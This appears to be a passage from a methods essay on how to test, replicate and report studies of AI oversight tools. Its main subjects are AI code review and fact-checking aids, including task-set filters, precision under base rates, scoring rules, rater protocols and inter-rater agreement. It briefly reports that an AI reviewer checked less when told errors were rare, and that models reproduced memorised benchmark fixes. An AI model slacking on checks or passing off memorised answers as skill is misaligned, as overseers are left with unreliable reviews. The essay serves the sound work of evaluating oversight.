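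Basili and colleagues also warned against assuming that people follow the procedure they are given. In the later perspective-based study, reviewers had to note which step had led them to each defect, so that the researchers could see whether the reviewers had used the technique. The equivalent for an oversight tool would be a log of which comments each reviewer opened. Without one, an outsider who repeats a test and finds no benefit can't tell whether the tool's comments were unhelpful or the reviewers didn't read them.

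*A Procedure and Guidelines for Analyzing Groups of Software Engineering Replications* (2020) describes a scale of replications that runs from repeating the same set-up to sharing only the original research question and aims. Researchers call a replication that deliberately changes something a differentiated replication. It makes sense to start near the exact end of the scale. If an exact repeat gives a different result, the likely causes are luck, an error or something missing from the written method. If the second team has also changed the reviewers, the model and the questions, any of those changes could explain the difference too. The second Anthropic dataset seems to lie near the exact end, and Recchia and colleagues' first experiment seems to lie far from it.

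It also matters who repeats a study. *A Framework for Software Engineering Experimental Replications* distinguishes internal replications, done by the original research group, from those done by other groups. An internal replication is easier because the researchers already know the experiment, but it may carry over any fault in the team's materials or habits. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) report a recent internal replication in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*. They asked 111 master's students to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four security flaws, then falsely told them that a person had written one of the fixes and let them choose again. There were signs that the students switched towards the supposedly human fix. The same team repeated the experiment with 14 professionals from three companies.

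Moving from students to professionals is the right sort of change, but 14 people are too few to establish much. If half of them behaved a certain way, the 95% margin of error would be about ±26 percentage points. Iannone and colleagues released their data and scripts, so another team could recruit more professionals and add to the result.

Researchers began sharing laboratory packages, an early form of what are now usually called replication packages, to make external replication easier. Basili, Shull and Lanubile recommended in a conference paper that a package cover materials, methods and experiences. Tufano and colleagues published a good modern one with their experiment on AI-assisted code review. It contains the invitation email, a description of every planted issue and the reviews that participants received. Their paper also reports that the team invited 82 developers, 40 agreed to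 take part, 32 completed at least one review, and the analysis used 29 so that each condition had equal numbers. An outsider can therefore ask whether the missing people affected the results, which nobody can do for CriticGPT's reviewers.

A package can still lack tacit knowledge, which is what its authors know but never thought to write down. *Replicating software engineering experiments* describes how a Brazilian and American collaboration repeated a perspective-based reading experiment in Brazil. It reports that know-how can be difficult to pass on even with an effective package.

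For *A City upon a Hill*, Fonseca, Dieste and Juristo (2021) spent two years observing an experienced software engineering research group and tried to repeat one of its experiments. The group had almost two decades of materials, but these described the activities only in general terms and left out their order. The newcomers needed the original experimenters' help to plan the study and to measure the results. The measurements depended on test cases that the experimenters interpreted by hand instead of running, a practice that looked dubious until they explained it. Even with their help, the results differed from the original ones. Fonseca and colleagues concluded that, at least for this group, no outsider could repeat an experiment faithfully without the original team. The study covers one experiment in one group, so it doesn't show how common this dependence is.

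The obstacle was measurement, and tests of oversight tools have a very similar step, in which a scorer decides whether a vague comment counts as catching a known bug. CriticGPT's scoring form is public, but scorers can't resolve every borderline case from a form. Publishing examples of difficult comments, with the score each received and the reason, would convey much more of what the scorers knew. A company could also find out what its package leaves out, with little effort, by giving it to a team that has never spoken to the authors and recording every question the team asks.

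### When the model has been replaced

A company might object that replication is wasted effort for AI. By the time an outside team has recruited its reviewers, the company has replaced the model, and an exact replication would only show how well a discontinued product worked. The expense strengthens the objection. Recchia and colleagues paid their 106 freelancers at least $840 each, or $89,000 in total, before bonuses.

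Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether the company's claim is about one version, such as "Reviewers using version 2 caught 75 of 100 bugs", or about a method, such as "Reviewers catch more bugs when they see a model's critique".

A claim about a version loses most of its interest when the version disappears, but not all. If the company cut back on human review because of that figure, the code it approved at the time may still be running. Reanalysis and audit require only records that the company has kept, not a working model. Even replication may be possible without one. Tufano and colleagues saved every review their participants saw, so a new group of developers could work from the same comments years after GPT-4 was withdrawn. The same would be true of CriticGPT, because the reviewers received its critiques already written.

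Saved output is no use for a tool that people talk to, because new participants will ask it new questions, so somebody has to preserve the model itself. A reasonable rule would be for a company to keep the tested version available to outside researchers for as long as it quotes the figure.

When a claim is about a method, a new model is a reason to repeat the study. Basili and colleagues similarly distinguished narrow hypotheses from broad ones. They noted that a claim about one kind of requirements document is easier to test than a claim about requirements in general, and that probably no single study could establish the broader claim. A company that advertises this year's tool with last year's figure is relying on a broad claim, even if it doesn't say so. If the benefit disappears when the model changes, the original study supported only a claim about the old version.

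The rule "answer if you know, otherwise defer" shows how a benefit could vanish. If people know a share *k* of the answers and the model gets a share *m* right, whether or not people know them, the pair's advantage over the model alone is:

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m* − *m* = *k*(1 − *m*)

With *k* at 43%, people add 18 points to the accuracy of a model that is right 57% of the time, 4 points if it is right 90% of the time, and less than 1 point if it is right 98% of the time. An exact replication with the 2022 model would keep finding the large advantage and would not show that it was shrinking. A replication with a current model would show the change. If the researchers also recorded what people believed before they saw the model's answer, it could show whether those people had caught any of the model's errors or had only supplied answers they already knew.

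## Task sets and the definition of an error

Anyone who wants to repeat a test of an oversight tool, with the old model or a new one, needs to know which items people reviewed and what errors those items contained. A company can change its headline figure a lot by picking different items or counting errors differently, even if the tool and the reviewers stay the same.

### Sampling and filters

A task set begins as a sample from some larger body of work, such as a month of a company's pull requests. The researchers then remove items that don't suit the test, and the result applies only to the kind of work that is left. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, built a test called c-CRAB from comments that people had written on open-source pull requests. They published the count after each step:

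| Step | Pull requests | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 671 | 1,313 |
| Keep comments that raise a concrete, checkable issue | 410 | 595 |
| Keep those that a model could turn into a working test | 339 | 481 |
| Keep those from which a coding agent could fix the code | 184 | 234 |

The filters kept 234 of the 1,313 comments, fewer than one in five. Each filter is reasonable, but together they favour small, definite problems over doubts about a design. A tool's score on the 234 comments is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on the other 1,079.

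A company could also raise its published recall by leaving out its largest changes. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) excludes pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, following Google's advice on how much code people can review effectively. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) includes them. The AI reviewers tracked in that study had pointed out 60% of the issues that developers went on to fix in pull requests of up to 50 lines, but only 26% in those of 1,000 lines or more.

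Filters can also remove all the sound code. Every pull request in c-CRAB contains a known issue. AACR-Bench required more than two comments on particular lines, at least one of which had led to a change. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) required at least two substantive comments from people. These are sensible ways to find pull requests that somebody reviewed properly, but they leave no way to measure how often a tool raises false alarms on sound code.

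### The share of items with errors

Suppose a company tests its reviewers on 1,000 items. Without the tool, they catch 60% of the faulty items and wrongly flag 5% of the clean ones. With the tool, they catch 80% and wrongly flag 10%. Precision depends heavily on how many of the 1,000 items are faulty.

| Faulty items | Condition | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | Without the tool | 300 | 25 | 92% |
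| 500 of 1,000 | With the tool | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 of 1,000 | Without the tool | 30 | 47.5 | 39% |
| 50 of 1,000 | With the tool | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The reviewers catch errors and raise false alarms at the same rates in both halves of the table. When half the items are faulty, the tool brings 100 extra catches for 25 extra false alarms, which most companies would accept. When one item in twenty is faulty, it brings 10 extra catches for 47.5 extra false alarms, or nearly five false alarms for each extra error caught. A customer whose code resembles the lower half would be badly misled by the upper half's precision of 89%.

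The general formula, where *r* is recall, *f* is the share of clean items that reviewers wrongly flag and *p* is the share of items that are faulty, is:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A reader needs *r* and *f*, not just the precision, to put in the value of *p* for their own work.

In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell correct review comments from plausible but wrong ones. After checking comments from popular Python projects by hand, they had 764 correct comments and 65 wrong ones, so about 8% were wrong. To balance the set, they made 370 more wrong comments by altering correct ones, which raised the share of wrong comments to 36%.

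GLM-5.3, the best general-purpose model Pan and colleagues tested, recognised 21% of the wrong comments and rejected about 1% of the correct ones. On the balanced set, 90% of the comments it rejected were wrong. If it kept the same rates on the original mix, that figure would fall to about 57%. Accuracy would rise, since a model that approved every comment would score 64% on the balanced set and 92% on the original mix. They published their counts and data, so anyone can make these corrections.

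### Seeded and natural errors

The correction assumes that models detect seeded errors as easily as natural ones, which is doubtful. Pan and colleagues altered comments by reversing a statement (for example, turning "not used" into "used"), swapping the name of a piece of code, or attaching the comment to the wrong place. Experts confirmed that each altered comment was false. But programmers who write wrong comments have more often misunderstood the code than accidentally left out a word like "not".

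The difference matters more when a tool was trained on the same kind of item. Pan and colleagues trained a model, Sentinel, on part of their set and tested it on the rest. It reached 77% accuracy, compared with 57% for the model they started from. They kept all comments from a pull request on the same side of the split, so Sentinel couldn't raise its score by memorizing a pull request. But its training data included all three kinds of alteration, so some of its gain may come from learning what an altered comment looks like. Separate scores for natural and seeded comments would help check this, though the test portion probably contains only about twenty natural ones.

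When a language model plants the errors, they can be too easy to find. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, a 2026 paper, describes errors that GPT-4 had put into an earlier test set. Some came with a code comment marking where the bug was, or a value containing the word "bug", so anybody could find them without understanding the program. The researchers got more realistic bugs by training a model on the differences between correct and faulty programs that people had written.

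Researchers often have to seed errors because natural ones are hard to collect. Outsiders seldom know which code a model wrote and can't see inside private projects, so *Tricky²* (2026) uses errors that models inserted on request. An AI company has neither problem with its own models and code, so it should explain why if it reports only seeded errors. The most informative choice is to test on both kinds and report the results separately, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT's two sets of bugs.

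### Who decides, and what counts as a match

People can disagree about whether something is an error, so a company has to state whose opinion decides. CodeReviewBench applies two definitions to many of the same tools. For the first, experts listed 136 issues in 50 pull requests, and a tool's comment counts if it matches one of them. For the second, a comment counts if the developer acts on it, which a language model judges from the later changes and discussion.

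For the 11 tools scored both ways, the two definitions produced fairly similar rankings on precision, with a correlation of 0.69 (a perfect match would be 1). On the score that combines precision and recall, the correlation was −0.05, so a tool's rank under one definition did not help predict its rank under the other. A company free to choose a definition after seeing the results could pick whichever ranked its own tool higher. The project's team discloses that most of its members work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and that two work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks.

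Both definitions need checking. Developers ignore correct comments when they are busy or have other priorities. Experts also make mistakes, and the team found at least three wrong or debatable entries on the experts' list, including a complaint about a method that the code's author had deliberately left unfinished.

Someone then has to decide whether a tool's comment describes the same problem as an entry on the list. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts a comment as a match if it scores at least two points. A comment earns three points for naming the exact line or one for coming within five lines, plus up to four for sharing keywords with the description of the error and one for naming the right type of error.

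Because the rule is explicit, a reader can see its weakness. A comment on the right line passes even if it is about a different problem. A comment that describes the bug correctly but gives a distant line number and the wrong type needs at least half the keywords to pass. If a company writes only "matched a known bug", outsiders can't tell whether it used a rule like this or a much stricter one.

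Scoring rules can be lenient in less visible ways. Pan and colleagues counted an answer as right if the model noticed the mistake and repaired it in a comment while working, even if it then approved the repaired version. This is defensible as a measure of understanding, but a person relying on the final verdict would have received the wrong one.

Errors also differ in severity. Suppose a set contains 90 minor errors and 10 serious ones. A tool that catches 81 minor errors and no serious ones has a recall of 81%. One that catches 45 minor errors and 9 serious ones has a recall of 54%, but is almost certainly better. Publishing recall for each grade of severity shows this difference, provided the company also explains who assigned the grades and by what standard.

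### An experiment with its materials in the open

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues illustrates how much a reader can do with a fully described task set. Its 29 participants were professional developers, one of whom had since become a graduate student. They produced 72 reviews, 24 under each of three treatments: no help, a review by GPT-4, and the supposedly machine-made review that covered every planted issue.

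The task set was six small programs, including a maze generator and a tic-tac-toe game, each written in both Java and Python. The versions were between 75 and 528 lines long. Two of the researchers and an outside professional checked the programs before the team planted the 48 issues. The team based the issues on a published classification of what reviewers find in practice, so most concerned structure or documentation and a minority were faults in the program's behavior. The team avoided bugs that made a program crash because they would have been too easy to find. The list of issues is published, so a reader who thinks one is trivial can leave it out and recalculate the results.

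| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Total time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Neither kind of help saved time, and the differences in time and confidence were small enough to be chance. The paper reports that reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues, but its averages, 7.1 issues kept out of 8.8, give 81%. The 89% is probably the average of each review's percentage, which gives a short review as much weight as a long one.

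Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review reported about four more issues than those working alone. Tufano and colleagues asked two developers from outside the study to grade the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues concluded from these grades that GPT-4's help added low-severity findings but no high-severity ones.

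That wording is a little too strong. It implies that the planted issues were the high-severity group and the rest were minor, but the median grade was 2 in all three groups, and the two graders agreed only modestly. GPT-4's additional issues were less important on average, but some may have been serious.

The GPT-4 result is out of date, since current models find far more issues. The treatment with the complete review remains more useful because it shows how people behave when a tool misses nothing. It can't show whether they would reject a false finding, as the complete reviews contained none. Every program also had at least one planted issue, so the experiment has no clean items.

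The design is still worth copying, particularly the decision to have outsiders grade findings of errors that nobody had planted rather than discard them. A company could run the same three treatments with today's tool and its own code.

### Valid findings that nobody had listed

Many tests do discard such findings. They measure recall only on errors that people already found, so a tool gets no credit for finding new ones. Suppose some code contains 100 errors, of which people have found 60. Tool A catches 45 of those 60 and none of the other 40. Tool B catches 40 of the 60 and 30 of the others. A has higher recall on the known errors, 75% to 67%, but B has higher recall on all 100, 70% to 45%.

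The same thing can happen to people using a tool. If the tool helps them find errors that nobody had listed, their measured recall doesn't rise, so the tool may look useless even though it helped.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood on January 1, 2025, and listed 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked AI agents to find bugs in the old code. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a high effort setting, had the highest recall, finding 20.8% of the listed bugs. Only 6.7% of its findings matched a listed bug, so the other 93% would count as false alarms if the list were treated as complete.

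To test that reading, Paina and colleagues gave a sample of findings from nine models to a panel of other models, which tried to demonstrate each bug by running the code. Excluding the cases it couldn't settle, the panel confirmed that 84% of the findings that had looked like false alarms, because they matched nothing on the list, were real bugs. A person who graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it on 93% of those that both could settle.

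The valid bugs were often ones that nobody was in a hurry to fix. Paina and colleagues estimated from the maintainers' rate of work that more than two-thirds of them would still be unfixed after ten years. A scorer should therefore record separately whether a finding is true and whether it is worth a reviewer's time.

A company could try to avoid the problem by making the list more complete. AACR-Bench began with 391 issues from human reviews. Six models then generated more candidates, 80 engineers checked them, and the list grew to 1,505. A tool that found exactly the original 391 would have 100% recall on the first list and 26% on the second.

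But all five tested models had helped generate the suggestions. The list therefore leans towards problems that those models can find, and if a new model finds a different problem, that counts as a false alarm. There is also no obvious point at which to stop looking for problems. CodeReviewBench reports that each new pass over the same 50 pull requests turned up real issues that the previous pass had missed.

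*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives no precision figure, on the grounds that comments missing from the reference answers may be valid. This avoids a misleading number, but it also means that a tool can make many bad comments without lowering its score.

A better solution is to have scorers judge a random sample of the unmatched comments, without knowing where each came from. If 40 of a tool's 100 comments match known errors, and scorers find that 24 of 30 sampled from the other 60 are valid, the estimated precision is 88%, instead of 40% when only matches count. The company can publish both figures along with the sampled comments.

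### Three ways to define a catch

Three studies from 2026 show how much the definition of an error affects what a test can detect. All use human reviewers' remarks as their reference answers.

Zhang and colleagues, who built c-CRAB, turned each remark into a short test that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. The AI reviewer comments on the code, a separate coding agent revises it in response, and the reviewer gets credit if the revised version passes. This removes a lot of human judgement from the scoring, and outsiders can run the tests themselves.

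It also mixes up finding an error with proposing the expected repair. In one case, a person objected to a 200-character limit on a database field and wanted a field type with no limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it to 400. The test checked for the unlimited type, so Claude Code got no credit.

Like that test, 192 of the 234 tests inspect the text of the code for a particular change. The other 42 run the code to see how it behaves. On those 42, three of the four tools tied at 38.1%, so most of the difference in their overall scores comes from tests that may depend on a particular repair. The results also don't show how many tests the coding agent would have passed without a review to guide it. A run with empty reviews would show this.

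The paper gives human reviewers a score of 100%, but that score was guaranteed because the tests came from their comments and the team had removed every comment that did not lead the coding agent to a passing fix. Two people read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% useful, but the pass rate does not count comments about problems the tests don't cover.

For SWE-PRBench, Kumar kept the reviewers' feedback as text and had a language model compare each AI comment with it. The model marks a comment "confirmed" if it raises the same underlying issue in the same area and calls for the same type of change. It marks a correct observation that no reviewer had made "plausible", and a false one "fabricated".

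The middle category is an improvement because it separates new findings from made-up ones. Still, a plausible comment doesn't raise recall, and a tool's overall score drops if more than 70% of its comments fall into that category. The reference answers also reflect the original reviewers' habits. If the reviewers overlooked a security hole and argued about names, the tool has to comment on names to score well.

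In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied changes to agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. They collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised and gave the same changes to three AI reviewers. Two human judges decided whether each concern appeared in the AI's review. To count a concern as caught, a judge had to quote a continuous passage from the review that raised the same concern and pointed in the same direction.

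The wording didn't have to match the person's, but the quotation had to exist, so anyone who doubts a verdict can read the passage and decide. The rule may miss a concern that an AI expresses only across several remarks. As with the tests in c-CRAB, an AI gets no credit for valid concerns that people hadn't raised.

| Reference answers | Tools and versions | Known issues caught |
|---|---|---|
| Tests made from review comments | Claude Code; Devin Review; PR-Agent; Codex (versions not stated) | 32.1%; 24.8%; 23.1%; 20.1% |
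| Feedback on pull requests | DeepSeek V3; Claude Haiku 4.5; Mistral Large 3; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.2%; 30.6%; 30.5%; 29.7% |
| | Mistral Small; Llama 3.3 70B; GPT-4o; GPT-4o-mini | 25.7%; 22.3%; 22.0%; 21.0% |
| Concerns about instruction files | OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro; Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6; Codex with GPT-5.5 | 3.9%; 3.2%; 1.3% |

Newer models have overtaken those named in the table, so these figures don't show the current state of AI review. They also aren't all on the same scale. Codex caught 20.1% of the issues in c-CRAB and 1.3% of the concerns about instruction files. Yang, He and Zhou take gaps of this kind as evidence that instruction files are unusually hard for AI to review.

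They may be right, but the two studies also used different filters. The c-CRAB team removed comments that it couldn't turn into a test, while Yang, He and Zhou kept questions such as whether a rule should exist at all. Codex's effort also played a part, since about a third of its reviews of instruction files were under 600 characters. Without the versions used in c-CRAB, a reader can't tell whether the two studies tested the same version of Codex.

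### Publishing the items or holding them back

Once a task set is public, anyone can look for wrong reference answers, badly designed filters and mistakes in the paper. For example, Kumar gives the share of pull requests whose problem is visible in the changed lines as 34% in one place and 66% in another. Readers can check both figures by counting the pull requests in the public dataset, which they couldn't do if it were private.

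The drawback is that models learn from public data. The answers to SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems, were public. According to CodeReviewBench, the set fell out of favour in February 2026, after leading models were found to reproduce its reference fixes word for word. An AI reviewer could similarly repeat a criticism it had read in training and appear perceptive.

Researchers can make this less likely. Kumar used recent pull requests, favoured lesser-known projects and dropped items that closely resembled those in known benchmarks. Yang, He and Zhou blocked the AI reviewers' web access and removed later project history, either of which could have revealed what people had said. These precautions don't eliminate the risk, and they become less effective as new models train on newer data.

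Leaks are less of a danger to a test of human reviewers than companies may suggest, because a leak after the reviews are in can't change what those reviewers did. A company has good reason to withhold items that it plans to reuse or that contain confidential material, but not other items it has finished with. It could keep this year's set private and publish last year's.

The company could also publish a random part of the current set and keep the rest private, perhaps under seal with an outside body. Outsiders could then judge the quality of the items and reference answers from the public part, while the private part would remain usable for testing. If later versions of the tool improve on the public items but not on the private ones, the gains probably come from exposure to the public answers. CodeReviewBench takes a related approach. It releases its code, its 50 expert-labelled pull requests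 and a sample of its other data, and adds new pull requests every day.

The public part must contain enough errors to be useful. If one item in twenty is faulty, 200 items drawn at random will include about ten errors, and a recall of 80% measured on ten errors has a margin of roughly 25 percentage points either way. Drawing 100 faulty and 100 clean items from a larger set reduces the margin to about 8 points. The company would then need to state the true share of faulty items so that readers can work out the precision to expect in practice.

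## Reviewers, scorers and the rules they work under

Two companies could test the same tool on the same task set and get different results because they hired different reviewers or gave them different instructions. The rater protocol records those choices, but researchers often publish little of it. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked for 20 details of procedure in 284 language-processing papers in which people judged AI-written text. The median paper reported seven. About half gave the raters' guidelines, 29% mentioned pay, and none used a power analysis (a calculation of how many judgements a study needs) to set the sample size. Mei and colleagues counted a detail as reported even if the mention was vague, so the real gaps are probably wider.

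A protocol that outsiders could follow would cover at least these points:

| Item | What the company should state |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Where reviewers came from, their experience, and how many started and finished |
| Training | The tutorial, practice items, any entry test, and what reviewers heard about the tool's accuracy |
| Pay | The rate, and whether it depended on speed or accuracy |
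| Time | The limit, and how long people actually took |
| Resources | Whether reviewers could run code, search the web or use other AI models |
| Interface | Screenshots of every condition |
| Order | Who saw which condition first, and whether anyone saw an item twice |
| Exclusions | Which people and judgements the company dropped, and when it made the rule |
| Scoring | The scorers' instructions, what they could see, and how they settled disagreements |

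### A benefit that disappeared with practice

The fact-checking study at Google DeepMind shows how much several of these items matter. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot had given real users. Three specially trained raters had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference answer. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Before starting, everyone took a short tutorial and had to answer every quiz question correctly.

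The main round had ten conditions, one with no help and nine with different displays of an AI assistant's work. Each condition had its own group of about 72 people, and each person rated about 36 sentences. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was lowest, because the researchers planned to use the assistant's answers alone for the rest.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant was right | Assistant was wrong |
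|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The paper's text doesn't give the last figure, but the others in that row imply it.)

Only the display of search results and quotations raised accuracy significantly. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts to it helped people more when the assistant was right, but lowered accuracy so much when the assistant was wrong that most of the gain disappeared. Three of the nine displays caused significant over-reliance, even though the researchers had warned participants that the assistant made mistakes. Each of these displays showed the assistant's overall verdict along with its reasoning, its confidence score or both.

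The paper is inconsistent about the size of the benefit. The caption of its main chart gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, while the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%. Readers can check this, because the assistant was right on 60.5% of these sentences:

0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 ≈ 67.4

So the lower figure is almost certainly correct, and the display raised accuracy by about six points instead of four. The result is still less secure than its p-value of 0.023 makes it look, because the team compared nine displays with the baseline. If none of the displays had any effect and the nine tests were independent, there would be a roughly 19% chance of getting at least one p-value that low.

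Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool, whose members had since practised on this task and on similar ones for other teams. Unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. It had also risen on the 280 hard sentences, to 74.1%, slightly above what the less practised raters had achieved with the best display. Search results and quotations no longer helped significantly, and the fullest display, which included verdicts and a confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Practice is the most likely reason unaided raters improved, although the average would also rise if weaker raters had left the pool.

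Practice may also have contributed to the paper's best overall result, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. When the assistant decided the sentences it was sure of and people decided the rest, accuracy on the whole set was 89.3% with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw the search results and quotations. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, and the assisted ones came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. When the researchers ran both conditions side by side with the practised pool, accuracy was 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with assisted people.

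Pay may also affect how much the display helps. The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, equal to the hourly rate, for people who got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the hard sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, while accuracy with search results and quotations fell from 73.3% to 72.4%. The display's advantage shrank from 6.0 points to 3.5 and was no longer significant. Neither change in accuracy was significant on its own, so this could be chance, but a company that pays its test reviewers differently from its everyday reviewers can't assume that the display will help both groups equally.

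Exclusion rules can matter as much. In the first round, Jain and colleagues analysed only the first 28 ratings from each person, so that fast raters wouldn't count too heavily. Judging by the paper's counts, this rule discarded nearly half of about 20,000 ratings. If people improve during a session, dropping their later ratings lowers the unaided average and leaves more room for a tool to improve on it. The rule is reasonable, but readers can judge its likely effect only because the paper reports it.

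The study supports only the claim that seeing search results and quotations helped Prolific raters who had little practice and no bonus for accuracy. A tool that helps a company's new contractors in spring may no longer help the same people by autumn. The test date and the reviewers' previous experience therefore belong beside the headline figure.

### Instructions, time and resources

Reviewers decide how carefully to check partly from what they have heard about the system. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. The model could look up facts to check drafts, 30% of which were faulty. It looked something up in all 40 reviews when told the true error rate, but in only 11 of 40 when told the rate was 3%. People may respond less mechanically, but a company that tells reviewers its tool is "97% accurate" is probably changing how carefully they check, and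 should publish the wording it uses.

Raters' pay can differ widely even within one study. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of grading professional work, raters from law firms took part pro bono, without extra pay, while a data company typically paid the others $100 to $150 an hour. The paper discloses this, so readers can ask whether the two groups took equal care.

A time limit can determine whether a tool seems to improve accuracy. If a tool helps people find the relevant lines faster, they may catch more bugs in ten minutes, but with a whole afternoon they may catch the same bugs and just finish sooner. Many researchers don't report the limit. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks, mostly for models that interpret images, and found that 49 included human results for comparison. Only one of the 49 stated a time limit.

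*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It requires a report that compares a model with people to state how long the people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, the report must also explain how the testers motivated the participants and how long they typically spent on a question. These details matter because rushed or bored people score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of an oversight tool, the tool would look more useful than it is if the reviewers working without it were rushed or bored.

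### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

Companies may be tempted to report speed or confidence instead of accuracy, because neither requires a reference answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, illustrates the danger. It examined how people check an AI agent that browses the web to answer questions. The agent leaves a trace, a log of its steps with screenshots. The researchers designed a new interface that added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from both to the relevant parts of the trace.

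Twelve employees of a large technology company tried both versions. With each version, they judged four of the agent's answers, two right and two wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the versions and tasks across participants. A timer turned red after five minutes, but people could continue.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
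| Mean time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence (1 to 7) when missing a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the paper's averages. By those counts, people caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. The four-point difference in accuracy comes from two correct answers that people using the ordinary trace rejected. With either version, people missed nearly half of the wrong answers, and with the new interface they felt surer of those mistakes. The researchers suspect that the green ticks on the checklist contributed. The interface ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if the trace was mistaken.

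The study had only 12 participants, so none of these results is firm. The 95% interval for the time saved when catching errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. The study also can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that this may have reduced the difference between the two versions. A company that allowed no browsing might have found a larger difference.

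Speed and accuracy can also improve together. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, people with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on average and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. But in the DeepMind study, every display made people slower, including the one that improved their accuracy. Readers can therefore infer very little about a tool's effect on accuracy from its effect on speed.

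### Blinding and agreement between scorers

Scorers can create a false difference between assisted and unassisted reviewers. Suppose both groups catch equally many bugs, and in each group 20 out of every 100 reviews contain a vague comment that might count as a catch. If scorers know which reviews were assisted and accept 70% of the vague comments in those but 50% in the others, the tool will appear to raise the catch rate by four percentage points. To prevent this, the company should hide from scorers which reviews were assisted and remove anything that gives it away, such as the tool's usual formatting. It can also ask scorers to guess which reviews were assisted and publish how often they were right.

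In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), four volunteers, including the paper's author, judged whether proposals written by AI models met a list of requirements. They worked through blinded sets and didn't see the closing passage in which the model assessed its own compliance. The author released the raters' instructions and the files for each set. Readers need to know about these precautions because an author who scores their own experiment has a stake in the result.

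Even blinded scorers may disagree, and the usual measure of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two scorers each examine the same 100 pieces of code:

| | Second scorer: error | Second scorer: no error |
|---|---|---|
| First scorer: error | 5 | 5 |
| First scorer: no error | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds impressive. But each says "no error" nine times in ten, so they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

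*p*ₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the table, 0.44 is a fairer description than 90% because both scorers saw an error in only five of the 15 pieces of code where at least one did. If each scorer had said "error" half the time, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. In their own study, Mei and colleagues agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions about the papers, with a kappa of 0.51.

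Kappa drops when errors are rare, even if the scorers are just as careful, so kappas from task sets with very different shares of faulty items aren't comparable. It also measures only agreement, and two scorers with the same blind spot can agree and both be wrong. This is a risk when scorers come from the same pool, as CriticGPT's did. The best solution is to publish the four counts in the table, so that anyone can calculate the measure they prefer, and to have an independent expert check a sample of the verdicts.

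### Why ten thousand ratings may not be many

A large number of ratings can come from a small number of people. Ratings by one person tend to resemble each other, because some people are consistently careful and others are consistently careless. If each person gives *m* ratings, and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, then *n* ratings carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

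*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

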